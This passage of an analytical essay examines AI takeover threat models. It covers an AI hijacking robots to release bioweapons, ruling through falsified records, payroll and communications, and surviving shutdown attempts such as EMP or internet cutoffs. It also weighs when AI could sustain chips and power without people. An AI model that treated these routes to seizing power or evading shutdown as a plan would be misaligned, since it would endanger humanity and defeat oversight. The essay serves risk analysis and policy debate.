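Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version without human assistants, which they call a simple path to catastrophe. Several companies are developing humanoid robots for warehouses, factories and homes, and they assume that future robots will be far more agile. In their scenario, somebody lets loose a capable AI, which hacks these robots. It devises several biological weapons and uses the robots to release them, leaving humanity unable to respond. It then rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, which could take much longer than a human lifetime.

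Hijacking robots removes the risk that a helper will refuse, confess or make a deal with the police. But the plan needs large numbers of skilled robots in useful places, which do not exist yet, and owners who fail to notice the hijacking or cannot stop it. The paper also doesn't explain who would make the weapons. Robots would need the practical skill that most of the novices in Boston lacked, and if people did the work, the AI would again depend on human helpers.

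Hendrycks and colleagues present the scenario only as a simplified baseline, and say other plans could be faster and rely less on robots. The scenario's last stage is the least developed. The AI could spend decades rebuilding only if its computers stayed on the whole time, so the robots would have to keep them powered and repaired from the first weeks after the attack.

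## Ruling through human workers and institutions

An AI that ruled over people instead of killing them could leave them at their jobs, but it would need their obedience, which no ruler gets through personal strength. António de Oliveira Salazar governed Portugal as a dictator from 1932 until he had a stroke in 1968, when the president appointed a successor. Nobody told Salazar, and until he died in 1970, visiting ministers listened to his instructions and then ignored them. He still believed he was in office, but he had no power because the people who used to carry out his orders had stopped. An AI could hold no office and still have power because many people carried out its instructions.

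### Orders that already come from a computer

A police officer who stops a driver checks the name against a database and makes an arrest if the screen shows a warrant, without asking who entered it. Clerks refuse benefits and bank staff freeze accounts on the strength of a record in much the same way. This is usually sensible, since the record is usually right and anyone who ignores it will have to explain why.

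The British Post Office trusted its accounting software, Horizon, over the people who ran its branches. From 1999 Horizon showed money missing from branches when none was, and courts convicted more than 900 branch operators of theft, false accounting and similar crimes. The High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon had contained serious errors, and Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

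So officials, lawyers and judges can act on false computer records for years, even while the victims protest. But each case looked like an ordinary theft, and the victims eventually won with the help of journalists and the courts. An order to arrest every opposition politician would look much stranger to the officers who received it.

### Records, pay, communications and a signature

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist, seized Berlin with the help of rebel troops. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut off the city's trams, gas and electricity. He gave up after four days. An AI that broke into a government's computers would have a functioning government but no soldiers, and it could avoid some of Kapp's difficulties. The officials who refused Kapp knew he was a usurper, whereas an AI could send officials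 routine-looking instructions from an account they trusted.

To rule through human institutions for long, an AI would first need to control the records that show who holds which post, who owns what and who is wanted by the police. Small changes might go unnoticed, but large ones would conflict with backups, paper copies and people's memories. For example, a general who read on a screen that he had been dismissed would probably call the minister to check.

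An AI that controlled a payroll system could reward cooperative departments and cut pay in others. However, banks would investigate if thousands of salaries failed to arrive, and they could stop the system during the investigation.

Control of communications matters most when people object. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, rebel soldiers took over the state broadcaster and made a newsreader read their statement. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call from a phone and asked his supporters to go into the streets. The coup had failed by the next morning. An AI that controlled the phone networks could have blocked his call or faked a different one, although it could not have stopped people from talking face to face.

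An AI would also need a human to sign official documents, because almost no country lets software hold office. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but he remained legally responsible for it. The human could be the AI's ally or someone it was blackmailing, but either might confess. A leader who followed an AI's advice because it was usually good would have nothing to confess, but the AI would have less control over that leader, who could reject its advice at any time.

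With all four, an AI could steer institutions whose staff still believed their orders were legitimate. People could still refuse any order they would refuse from a human ruler, and the AI would need other people, or machines, to force them to obey.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Lee made the concession about people wearing cameras and earpieces in answer to Cotra, who asked whether a thousand humans doing unskilled physical labour under such direction might keep an AI population going. The AI would supply the expertise, so it would not need specialists such as chip-factory engineers.

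Lee gave his estimate of tens of millions in reply to that figure. He also thought that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI would hardly need people, since it could keep replacing poor robots that broke down every week. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI would depend on so few humans for long.

Cotra then explained that she had meant a world with millions of robots, in which people handled only the leftover tasks, as they do in today's most automated factories. Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few, because the leftover tasks are scattered and an AI could not gather the workers in one place. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines need help, and somebody else has to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. He was unsure whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Geography seems to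 be the strongest part of his case, since an AI could give workers knowledge through an earpiece but would still need them on site.

The number of workers an AI needs also matters politically. Cotra said that once it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Paying ten million workers $50,000 each would cost $500 billion a year, while giving a thousand workers $1 million each would cost $1 billion. A thousand people would also fit on one guarded site, whereas ten million would live among everyone else.

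AI could fairly easily watch even ten million workers, since assigning one copy of a model to each would take about 3% of the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's scenario. But a copy that sees a worker stop working still can't make him resume.

History gives less reason than Lee does to expect that people would refuse to live this way. In August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them forced, made up roughly a quarter of Germany's workforce. But that system depended on human guards, foremen and police, most of whom supported it, feared the regime or at least went along with it. An AI without robots would have to recruit its own enforcers, any of whom could change sides.

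### How far software manages people now

A milder form of control by earpiece already exists in many warehouses, where software tells workers through a headset which shelf to go to and how many boxes to take. The workers read out a number printed on the shelf to confirm that they are in the right place, and the software gives the next instruction.

Software can also discipline people. Documents made public in 2019 showed that Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse in a little over a year for working too slowly. Amazon's system tracked each worker's speed and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, although managers could override it.

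Delivery software mostly controls people through deadlines. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre food delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders drove through red lights to keep up, and the software learned from their faster times. After a public outcry, the two biggest platforms quickly added a few minutes of leeway.

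Workers resist mostly by exploiting the software. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers for *Working with Machines* (2015) and found that some switched off the app to avoid areas or passengers they did not want. In 2019, drivers at an airport near Washington switched off their apps together for a few minutes so that the software detected a shortage and raised fares. In 2020, Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago hung phones in trees close to a collection point, apparently because the software offered jobs to the nearest phone.

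A more capable manager with a camera on every worker would catch tricks like these. It would have more trouble with people quitting. Before the pandemic, Amazon lost and replaced about 150% of its hourly workforce each year, which is possible only when there are plenty of new people to hire. Collective resistance is slower than quitting. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in New York voted to form a union in 2022 and still had no contract three years later.

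These cases show that many people will take detailed instructions from software for eight or ten hours a day. But they do it for wages, at a company they recognise, and they can go home or find another job. We can infer little from this about what they would do if they knew that an AI had seized power, or if no other employer were left.

### Why refusal protects people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Gorbachev wanted commandos to storm the Russian parliament building. The commandos' officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their support. The head of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into systems that an army later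 used. A small group with sole access to very capable AI might gain an overwhelming advantage in planning, hacking and weapons design.

*AI-enabled coups* is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, but its argument also applies to an AI acting for itself. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes an AI takeover much easier, because he must trust the AI to seize power for him and can't easily use humans to control it. A counterargument is that an AI which took over a country on somebody's instructions, and then handed him the power, would have given some evidence that it was obedient. However, a misaligned AI might also hand over power for a while if it expected a better opportunity later.

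Software alone could take over much of the work of tax offices, intelligence agencies and ministries, but arrests and crowd control would still need people or robots. An AI that had replaced the clerks but not the police would face fewer workers who might object, though those who remained would be armed.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how people could lose this protection without a coup. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Wages account for around 60% of the US economy's output, and household spending for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator can't mistreat his security forces too badly, because they might overthrow him or stand aside while somebody else does.

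If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments have a reason to replace people, and those that don't will lose out to those that do. This can happen without any AI plotting it. Voting might continue, but the government would no longer depend on voters' taxes or labour. Kulveit and colleagues add that sharing out the profits of AI could make matters worse in one respect, since people living on state payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens.

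The comparison has limits. Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all of the physical work, yet they have very little political power because the government can send them home and hire others. A ruler's need for workers protects them only if they can refuse together and are hard to replace.

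Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI will become a better substitute for people in almost every role, including physical ones. As long as robots are poor at repairs and policing, the people who do those jobs would keep some of their leverage even if office workers lost theirs. Unlike most takeover scenarios, this one could happen without any AI deciding to take control. It might be hard to tell whether it was a takeover while elections were still taking place.

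### Strikes and who can replace the strikers

Some workers have far more leverage than others. In May 1974, Protestant workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a new government that shared power between Protestants and Catholics. Power station workers cut the electricity supply, and the British army lacked the expertise to run the stations without them. The government fell after two weeks. Threats from armed groups had kept many other people at home, but control of the electricity was decisive.

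By contrast, more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers lost their jobs after going on strike in 1981. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept most flights going while the government trained replacements.

An AI that ruled through people would be more vulnerable to the first kind of strike, because its data-centre technicians and power-line crews would be hard to replace quickly. The AI could weaken such a strike by paying some of them very well, recording how they worked, or keeping spare parts and fuel in reserve. It could also threaten to cut off a town's wages or water.

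Strikers would have to know whom they were striking against. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025), an exercise on the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, asked participants to act as a committee of senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, partly because the answer affected how other countries would respond. If security officials would struggle to do this, a repair crew receiving normal work orders would have even less evidence. Strikers would also need to contact each other, possibly over networks the AI controlled.

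A strike or blackout would usually harm people before it affected data centres. Large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or two, while most homes have neither. When that fuel runs low, the data centres need deliveries, so a power cut would work much better if drivers refused to make them. But many hospitals rely on the same kinds of generator and the same drivers, so a refusal could harm patients. The strikers in Northern Ireland faced this problem and let some supplies through to essential services.

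### Shutting an AI down by force

If people could not stop an AI by refusing to work for it, governments might try to destroy it or cut it off. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States could in theory use quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world.

The most drastic option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. He estimated that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The metal walls of a data centre could still weaken the pulse tenfold. The attack might do more harm to the power grid, and so to the people fighting the AI, than to the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for the start of a nuclear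 war.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. One method would be to disable the system that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses. Another method would be for the largest network companies to stop announcing routes for traffic, which would require control of many firms outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thought this was infeasible, though disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Any of these measures would also interrupt banking, public safety services and the communications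 people needed to coordinate a response. At best they would contain the AI, and somebody would still have to remove it from the computers it had reached.

His third option was to release specialised AI tools. Some would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed, and others would find and delete it. These tools are speculative, and people might lose control of them as well. He concluded that none of the three options was likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis.

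This bleak assessment concerns a harder case than rule through human workers, because Vermeer assumed an AI that could function without human maintainers. He also deliberately left out non-technical responses and local measures such as cutting power to data centres. Where the targets are known, he thought authorities might well prefer a local power cut to a nuclear pulse. An AI that still depended on people would be vulnerable to such a power cut and to people refusing to repair the damage afterwards. It would be less vulnerable if it had copies in many countries, because one government could not cut power to them all.

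Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. An AI that ruled through human workers would probably fall in the first group for as long as it needed them, but the harm caused by regaining control could grow every year. A country that had handed its payments, hospital scheduling and grid control to the same AI would lose all of them when it switched the AI off. Operators could reduce that harm beforehand by keeping manual controls, like those used to restore Ukraine's power, and training staff to work them.

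## Keeping chips and power running without people

An AI that ruled through human workers would always be vulnerable to a strike or a power cut. It would avoid this weakness if it could maintain its own machines, and it could then carry on even if everyone died. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support it, that could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. This is a stricter condition than RAND's for extinction, which required only that an AI could keep running without human maintainers.

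The definition depends on what people have already built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to maintain a power station with robots, but if people still did the work by hand, no robots would be on site to replace them when they died. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition. She expects companies to automate the work as soon as AI can do it, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. She also expects a period when robots and AI do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the last few human workers are replaceable.

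The AI systems' most urgent task would be keeping the existing equipment working. At first they could multiply without new hardware by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. These gains would eventually run out, and the systems would then need new chips, which would require mines, factories, transport and more electricity. Over centuries, they would also have to cope with scarce materials, their own pollution and solar storms that can damage power grids.

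### How long each part would run

Power grids need constant attention because supply has to match demand from second to second. On 14 August 2003, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not realise that power lines were failing. Three lines sagged into overgrown trees and failed. About an hour after the first failure, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The operators were at their desks throughout, but because they didn't know about the failures, the grid was almost unattended for that hour.

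An AI could probably run a grid control room better than if it were left unattended, because much of an operator's job is reading screens and sending commands. But it could not clear a fallen tree or mend a line. American homes lose power a little more than once a year on average, and a crew usually restores it within hours. Without crews, these outages would be permanent. If the average is 1.3 a year and the faults are independent, half of all homes would have lost power after about six months, even if every power station kept working. Big data centres would last longer because they have stronger connections, often from two directions. But many power stations would stop well before then, for lack of fuel or because a fault had tripped their safety systems. Hydroelectric dams might run for weeks or months.

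Data centres could run on their generators for a day or two, but only with continuous cooling. When London reached 40 °C in July 2022, cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centres, and both companies switched off machines to prevent damage.

Chip factories depend heavily on the grid. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut hit a group of memory-chip factories in Yokkaichi, Japan, and restoring full production took about a month. In modern factories, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines and few people work on the factory floor, but engineers still have to clean the machines, adjust them and replace worn parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. ASML, the Dutch company that builds TSMC's most complex machines, employs more than 40,000 and buys parts from thousands of suppliers.

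The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains in Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but people at the sites repair them. Much of the very pure quartz used to make crucibles for melting silicon comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene hit the town in September 2024, mining stopped for about two weeks. Chip production continued because stocks were large enough, so a break in the quartz supply might take months to affect it.

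| Part of the chain | People who do the work now | Rough time it would run unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | About 400,000 in the US power industry | Hours to weeks |
| Data-centre generators | A few technicians at each site | A day or two |
| Chip factories | More than 80,000 at TSMC alone | Until the first power cut |
| Merchant ships | About 1.9 million seafarers | Perhaps a day, since many engine rooms already run unattended overnight |

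These workforces add up to far less than Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. The total depends on where the counting stops, and it grows quickly once it includes the people who make the ships' engines, mine the copper and build the roads, although most of these people also serve the rest of the economy. But a robot workforce would not need farms, schools or hospitals, which employ a large share of the world's workers. A count of the people who support AI today might therefore overstate how much work robots would have to take over, though nobody has counted either the people or the work.

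### How long the chips would last

Chips wear out much more slowly than the power supply does. If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is N(t) = N₀(1 − f)^t, where N₀ is the number at the start.

Meta published figures on chip failures in 2024, when it described training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. The chips themselves caused 148 of these faults, and their attached memory caused 72. That is 220 failures among 16,384 chips, or 1.34% in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% a year. At that rate, half the chips would fail in a little over seven years.

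This is probably too pessimistic. Some of the faulty chips may have worked again after a restart, and Meta was running them close to their limits. An AI that could not buy more chips would have good reason to run them less hard. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder full of nitrogen on the seabed off Orkney, where nobody could repair them. They failed at one-eighth the rate of a similar group on land, perhaps partly because no one was there to knock them. But they were ordinary servers that produced less heat than AI chips, and their electricity came by cable from the shore.

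The table shows the share of chips still working at three possible failure rates.

| Years without replacements | 9% a year | 3% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 | 62% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 39% | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 15% | 54% | 82% |
| 30 | 6% | 40% | 74% |

The formula assumes that a ten-year-old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. But fans, power supplies and solder joints age, so the later rows are probably optimistic. One broken shared part in a server may also leave eight good chips idle until somebody moves them. Even so, the chips would last far longer than the grid, which would probably fail within weeks. Once the generators ran out of fuel, every chip that relied on the grid would stop, including undamaged ones. In its first months without people, an AI would need electricity and a way to repair things far more than it would need a chip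 factory.

### The forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. She wrote that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep developing for centuries. Lee's median was 50 years, with a chance below 10% that it would happen within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never would.

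Cotra's forecast relies on AI becoming much more capable in general while companies automate chip making, power and construction. She expects both, the latter because demand for AI chips already exceeds what TSMC can make. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. Companies in the industry sell mostly to other businesses and like new technology, and an AI company could buy a supplier that was slow to automate.

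Lee's forecast comes from years of writing about machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship's simple sidewalk robots delivered lunch to students, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects maintenance costs and thin profit margins are the reason. Waymo's driverless cars now work but will still need years to replace most taxis. He thinks even a robot with all the abilities of a human body would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype to the hundreds of millions the economy would need, especially if its motors wore out every week.

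The Starship example is stronger evidence about mining, road haulage and power-line repair, which look more like lunch delivery, than about chip making. A company that delivers lunches has little money to spend on better robots, whereas a chip maker that cannot keep up with its orders has plenty. When Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, asked about the less profitable parts of the chain, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would take on many physical jobs at about the same time, as language models learned to write essays, code and hold conversations from one broad course of training. Her forecast therefore depends on robots improving in that way, and Lee thinks robot bodies are far from good enough.

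Lee also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. This seriously weakens a ten-year forecast of complete self-sufficiency, because nobody earns much by removing the last worker from a factory. AI systems could run nearly everything and still stop a few months after the last human died. This would be only limited reassurance about a takeover, since a very small human workforce would be easier to coerce or bribe, as Cotra pointed out.

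Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, gave a much longer estimate in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024). He concluded that complete independence from people could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could make it much faster. With ChatGPT, he drew up a list of 21 technologies an AI would need to survive without people, from self-repair and energy supply to ethical judgement. He then asked five language models to rate the difficulty of each from one to five, where five meant that a solution might take over a century.

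This is weak evidence about timing. The models could only repeat or combine what people had written by early 2024, and an AI could keep its power on without good ethical judgement. Yamakawa makes a more valuable point, that people can bargain with AI systems as long as those systems can't sustain themselves, because people can offer or withhold what the systems need. Humanity might therefore deliberately delay AI self-sufficiency to keep that advantage. He warned that the delay could also make an uneasy relationship with AI hostile.

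### Know-how in chip factories

In the debate, Lee asked what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the setting that stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook might be in the same position.

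The United States once lost and recovered this kind of knowledge on a small scale. It stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads, in 1989, and later dismantled the plant. When it needed more from 2000 onwards, few of the people who had made it were still on staff and the records were incomplete. Engineers spent most of the decade learning to make it again, partly because the original process had relied on an impurity whose importance nobody had understood.

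That was one material, whereas an advanced chip goes through something like a thousand steps. But a large AI population could work on many steps at once, and it would not need anyone's approval or budget. TSMC's first factory in Arizona suggests that know-how transfers fairly quickly when experienced workers move, but an AI in a world without people would have no workers to bring in. TSMC delayed the factory in 2023 because it could not find enough skilled workers, brought in technicians from Taiwan, and reportedly matched the quality of its Taiwanese factories within a few months of starting production.

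Cotra replied that AI systems would already have learned this know-how, because companies would train them on it to save money and expand production. She also said that future AI systems might be so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether companies would gain as much from the training as Cotra supposed. He agreed that building more chip factories would be very profitable, but suspected that most routine tasks in them were already automated. The remaining staff deal with unexpected problems, often at night, using knowledge that is hard to pass on. If he is right, the training data Cotra is counting on would be hardest to collect for the tasks that matter most. But AI systems that already worked alongside these engineers, watching through cameras and reading machine logs, would pick up much of this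 knowledge over several years without anyone setting out to record it.

Cotra's reply about trial and error is plausible for a very capable system, but the process would take time. If an AI population had reliable power for 100,000 chips and needed 10,000 of them to relearn how to make more, it would have about 24 years before too few chips remained at a 9% annual failure rate, and about 230 years at 1%. If relearning took the "decades" Lee describes, the AI population could run out of time at the higher rate but still finish at the lower one.

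### Skipping factories and robots

Discussions of self-sufficiency usually assume that AI systems would copy the human economy, with steel robots replacing people. Lee himself questioned this, noting that people have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways but cannot build a bird. He wondered if a robot that works for years and heals after a cut might also need a completely different kind of technology.

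Cotra instead took biology's success at this as a reason to think AI systems might skip robots and develop tiny machines based on biology, which could copy themselves using common elements. She imagined that the AI systems of the distant future might run inside something like bacteria and reproduce within hours, without needing a quartz mine or a grid. She would not give this route a very low probability. Lee accepted that enough clever AI would probably find a solution, but thought it could take decades.

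Nobody knows how many rounds of physical testing this route would take, which is also a weakness of the molecular machines that Yudkowsky imagined. In addition, the machines would have to compute as well as reproduce. Bacteria that could build solar cells would be very useful to an AI, but the AI would still need something to run on. Brains show that living tissue can compute on very little power, but no one has found a way to move a trained AI model into it.

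### Why Turchin thinks extinction needs robots first

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher who has long written about existential risks, made the case for robots most directly. Like Cotra, he thought an AI without robots could rule people but would stop running if it killed everyone. To kill everyone and keep the planet, it would first need what he called human-independent robotic infrastructure.

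He thought self-copying molecular machines would suit an AI best, because it could build them in secret and would need no people afterwards. Many readers find this far-fetched, so he took a harder case, in which such machines don't work and AI never becomes vastly more intelligent than people. His scenario for that case has three steps.

1. An AI takes over one country, perhaps as an adviser to a leader who wins elections or through a military coup, and hides this by ruling through human figureheads.
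2. It uses the country to build robots that build more robots, together with the chip factories and power supplies to support them, much of it underground.
3. It attacks the rest of humanity with a combination of biological weapons, nuclear strikes and drones.

An AI that started a nuclear war too early might destroy the chip factories it would need later. Turchin pointed out that Skynet makes this mistake in the *Terminator* films.

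Turchin's second step is the least plausible. He thought it might take around a year, with chip factories as the main obstacle, but he also wrote that the infrastructure would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. Growth on that scale in about a year is very hard to believe. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started production in late 2024. A faster project in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little under two years to build, with experienced contractors and equipment that suppliers around the world already knew how to make. An underground economy the size of the world's would also need imports, produce heat and attract the attention of every intelligence service. Turchin considered the AI's country most vulnerable to attack during this period.

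One reply to his argument was that the AI would not need to hide anything. If it could offer data centres that robots maintained, human companies would happily buy them and help with whatever the robots couldn't yet do. The robot part of the economy would outgrow the human part and outbid it for land, security guards and political influence. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly argues that superintelligent systems would probably end up in charge of important infrastructure without doing anything hostile, and could use it to build power supplies and supply chains that no human supervised.

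This is a more believable way to get the robots than a year of secret work underground, but it would be slower because it could go no faster than ordinary commercial automation. Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast that will be. Because it would happen in the open, governments could require that people keep the skills and physical access needed to run essential systems.

Another reply was that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. It could damage civilisation badly enough that nobody could resist, and deal with the survivors later. That would remove most of the need for a perfectly coordinated attack, but it would make the AI's survival harder, because it would have to run on whatever infrastructure was left.

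### Rebuilding from salvage

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) considers an old scenario in which a small team's AI, a "brain in a box in a basement", becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or months while using very little computing power. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, and a critic discussed whether an AI could survive the collapse of civilisation. The critic argued that even a superintelligence would struggle with logistics, and that any technology that freed it from long supply chains would take at least a year of physical experiments to develop.

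Byrnes replied that an AI could hire, trick or threaten people into doing most of what it wanted, including releasing new diseases. If the grid then failed, Byrnes argued, the AI could rebuild as long as it had one chip connected to a solar panel and one teleoperated robot. The critic answered that such robots and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. Unless AI systems had already automated the economy, the critic expected them to need at least 300 to 3,000 years to produce robots again, because people have used up the easily accessible resources and the systems would have very little computing power left.

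Byrnes then imagined a simpler case in which everyone on Earth died and one chip was left running an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a solar panel and two robots. The robots could collect chips from nearby houses and later from data centres, and each new chip and panel would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels work for about 30 years, chips can last for decades if kept cool and free of dust, and one robot could repair the other. Students have built clumsy robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal. He thought the AI would eventually manage to make new chips.

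The critic objected that the power would fail within two weeks, citing two Reddit posts. Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels for that reason. The critic had missed this, and conceded that the AI could then rebuild, though "painfully and slowly". The Reddit posts were poor evidence, but the claim was roughly right about the grid, though it didn't apply to a machine running on its own solar panels.

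So Byrnes won the argument about whether recovery was possible in his scenario, but the two never settled how long it would take. They also still disagreed about computing power. Byrnes assumed that an AI as capable as a human could run on about one chip, while the critic expected the first really powerful AI systems to need far more. Almost everything else in the scenario depends on the number of chips. A seven-kilowatt rooftop solar system produces about one kilowatt on average over a year, roughly what a top AI chip and its host computer use. The table shows how many such roofs each copy of the AI would need, not counting batteries for the night.

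| Chips needed for one copy | Power | Houses with solar roofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kilowatt | 1 |
| 8 (one server) | 10 kilowatts | About 10 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | About 12,000 |

Two robots could probably wire up one house, and in time ten, but they would break before they wired up 12,000. Today's evidence is closer to the middle row than to the bottom one. DeepSeek-V3, a large model that anyone can download, takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight high-end chips. But it is far less capable than von Neumann was, and controlling a robot in real time might take more computing than writing text does.

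A larger group of robots is also less likely to die out. Suppose robots build working copies of themselves at a rate b and break beyond repair at a lower rate d, each independently of the others. The chance that a group of n robots eventually dies out is then (d/b)^n. If a robot builds a copy every four months and lasts five months, on average, d/b is 0.8. Two robots would have a 64% chance of dying out, ten would have about an 11% chance, and a hundred would have practically none. If robots broke faster than they could build copies, a group of any size would eventually die out.

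This calculation favours an AI with a robot factory over one with two robots in a garage. The critics' best point against the salvage scenario came from a participant in the discussion of Turchin's argument, who suspected that each robot built from old car parts would be less precise and less reliable than the one that built it, while the work would wear out the original. The breakdown rate d would then rise with every generation until it overtook b. Better spare parts would prevent this for a while, and a dead civilisation would leave plenty of them, from factory robots to warehouses of motors and bearings, but they would eventually run out or corrode.

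The AI would have to spend that time learning to make chips. Byrnes argued that a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than the real one, which companies have designed to keep costs down. His example was electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons. The most advanced factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns and are much easier to make, but they are extremely slow. Byrnes imagined square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them.

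A small AI population would need far fewer replacement chips. Keeping 100,000 chips running at a 9% annual failure rate would take 9,000 new chips a year, or 300 wafers if each gave 30 working chips. Electron-beam machines could draw the patterns on these wafers. The time to draw one layer is the electron dose the material needs per unit of area, multiplied by the area and divided by the beam current. With a typical dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a standard wafer of about 700 square centimetres and a strong beam of 100 nanoamps, one layer takes about 58 hours, compared with less than half a minute on an ultraviolet machine. At 80 layers per wafer, drawing all 300 wafers in a year would take about 160 machines, or 1,600 if the fine detail needed a beam ten times weaker.

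Slow drawing would therefore not stop a patient AI from replacing its chips. The hundreds of other steps might stop it, since it would also need very pure silicon and chemicals, machines that deposit and etch layers a few atoms thick, and memory chips as well as processors. Making older, simpler chips would not save much trouble, because a home computer chip of the early 1990s did about 10^8 calculations a second, and one of Karnofsky's human-level copies would need a million of them.

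The critic's estimate of 300 to 3,000 years is a guess, and so is Byrnes's confidence that the AI would eventually succeed. Humanity took 72 years to get from the first transistor to chips made with extreme ultraviolet light, but it had billions of people and had to discover everything itself. An AI starting from salvage would have textbooks but a much smaller workforce. It would also put its own survival at great risk, which it could avoid by leaving people alive until robots had replaced them in the power stations and chip factories.

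## How the spread of robots lowers the threshold

An AI that left people alive while robots took over their jobs would need fewer of them each year. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many:

H = T(1 − a)

T is the number of workers the AI's supply chain needs at today's level of automation, a is the share of their work that machines have since taken over, and H is the number of people still needed. In the table, T is 30 million, in line with Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. The last column shows an AI economy ten times as large, because the number of data centres and chip factories is growing.

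| Share of the work automated | People needed if T is 30 million | People needed if T is 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Going from 99% to 99.99% cuts the number of people needed a hundredfold, but it may take a long time. Lee pointed out that Waymo's software was already handling 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

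### Where Lee and Cotra disagree

If automation stalls at 95% to 99%, as Lee expects, and T is 30 million, an AI would still need between 300,000 and 1.5 million people. Automation would have to reach about 99.99% to reduce that to the few thousand that worry Cotra.

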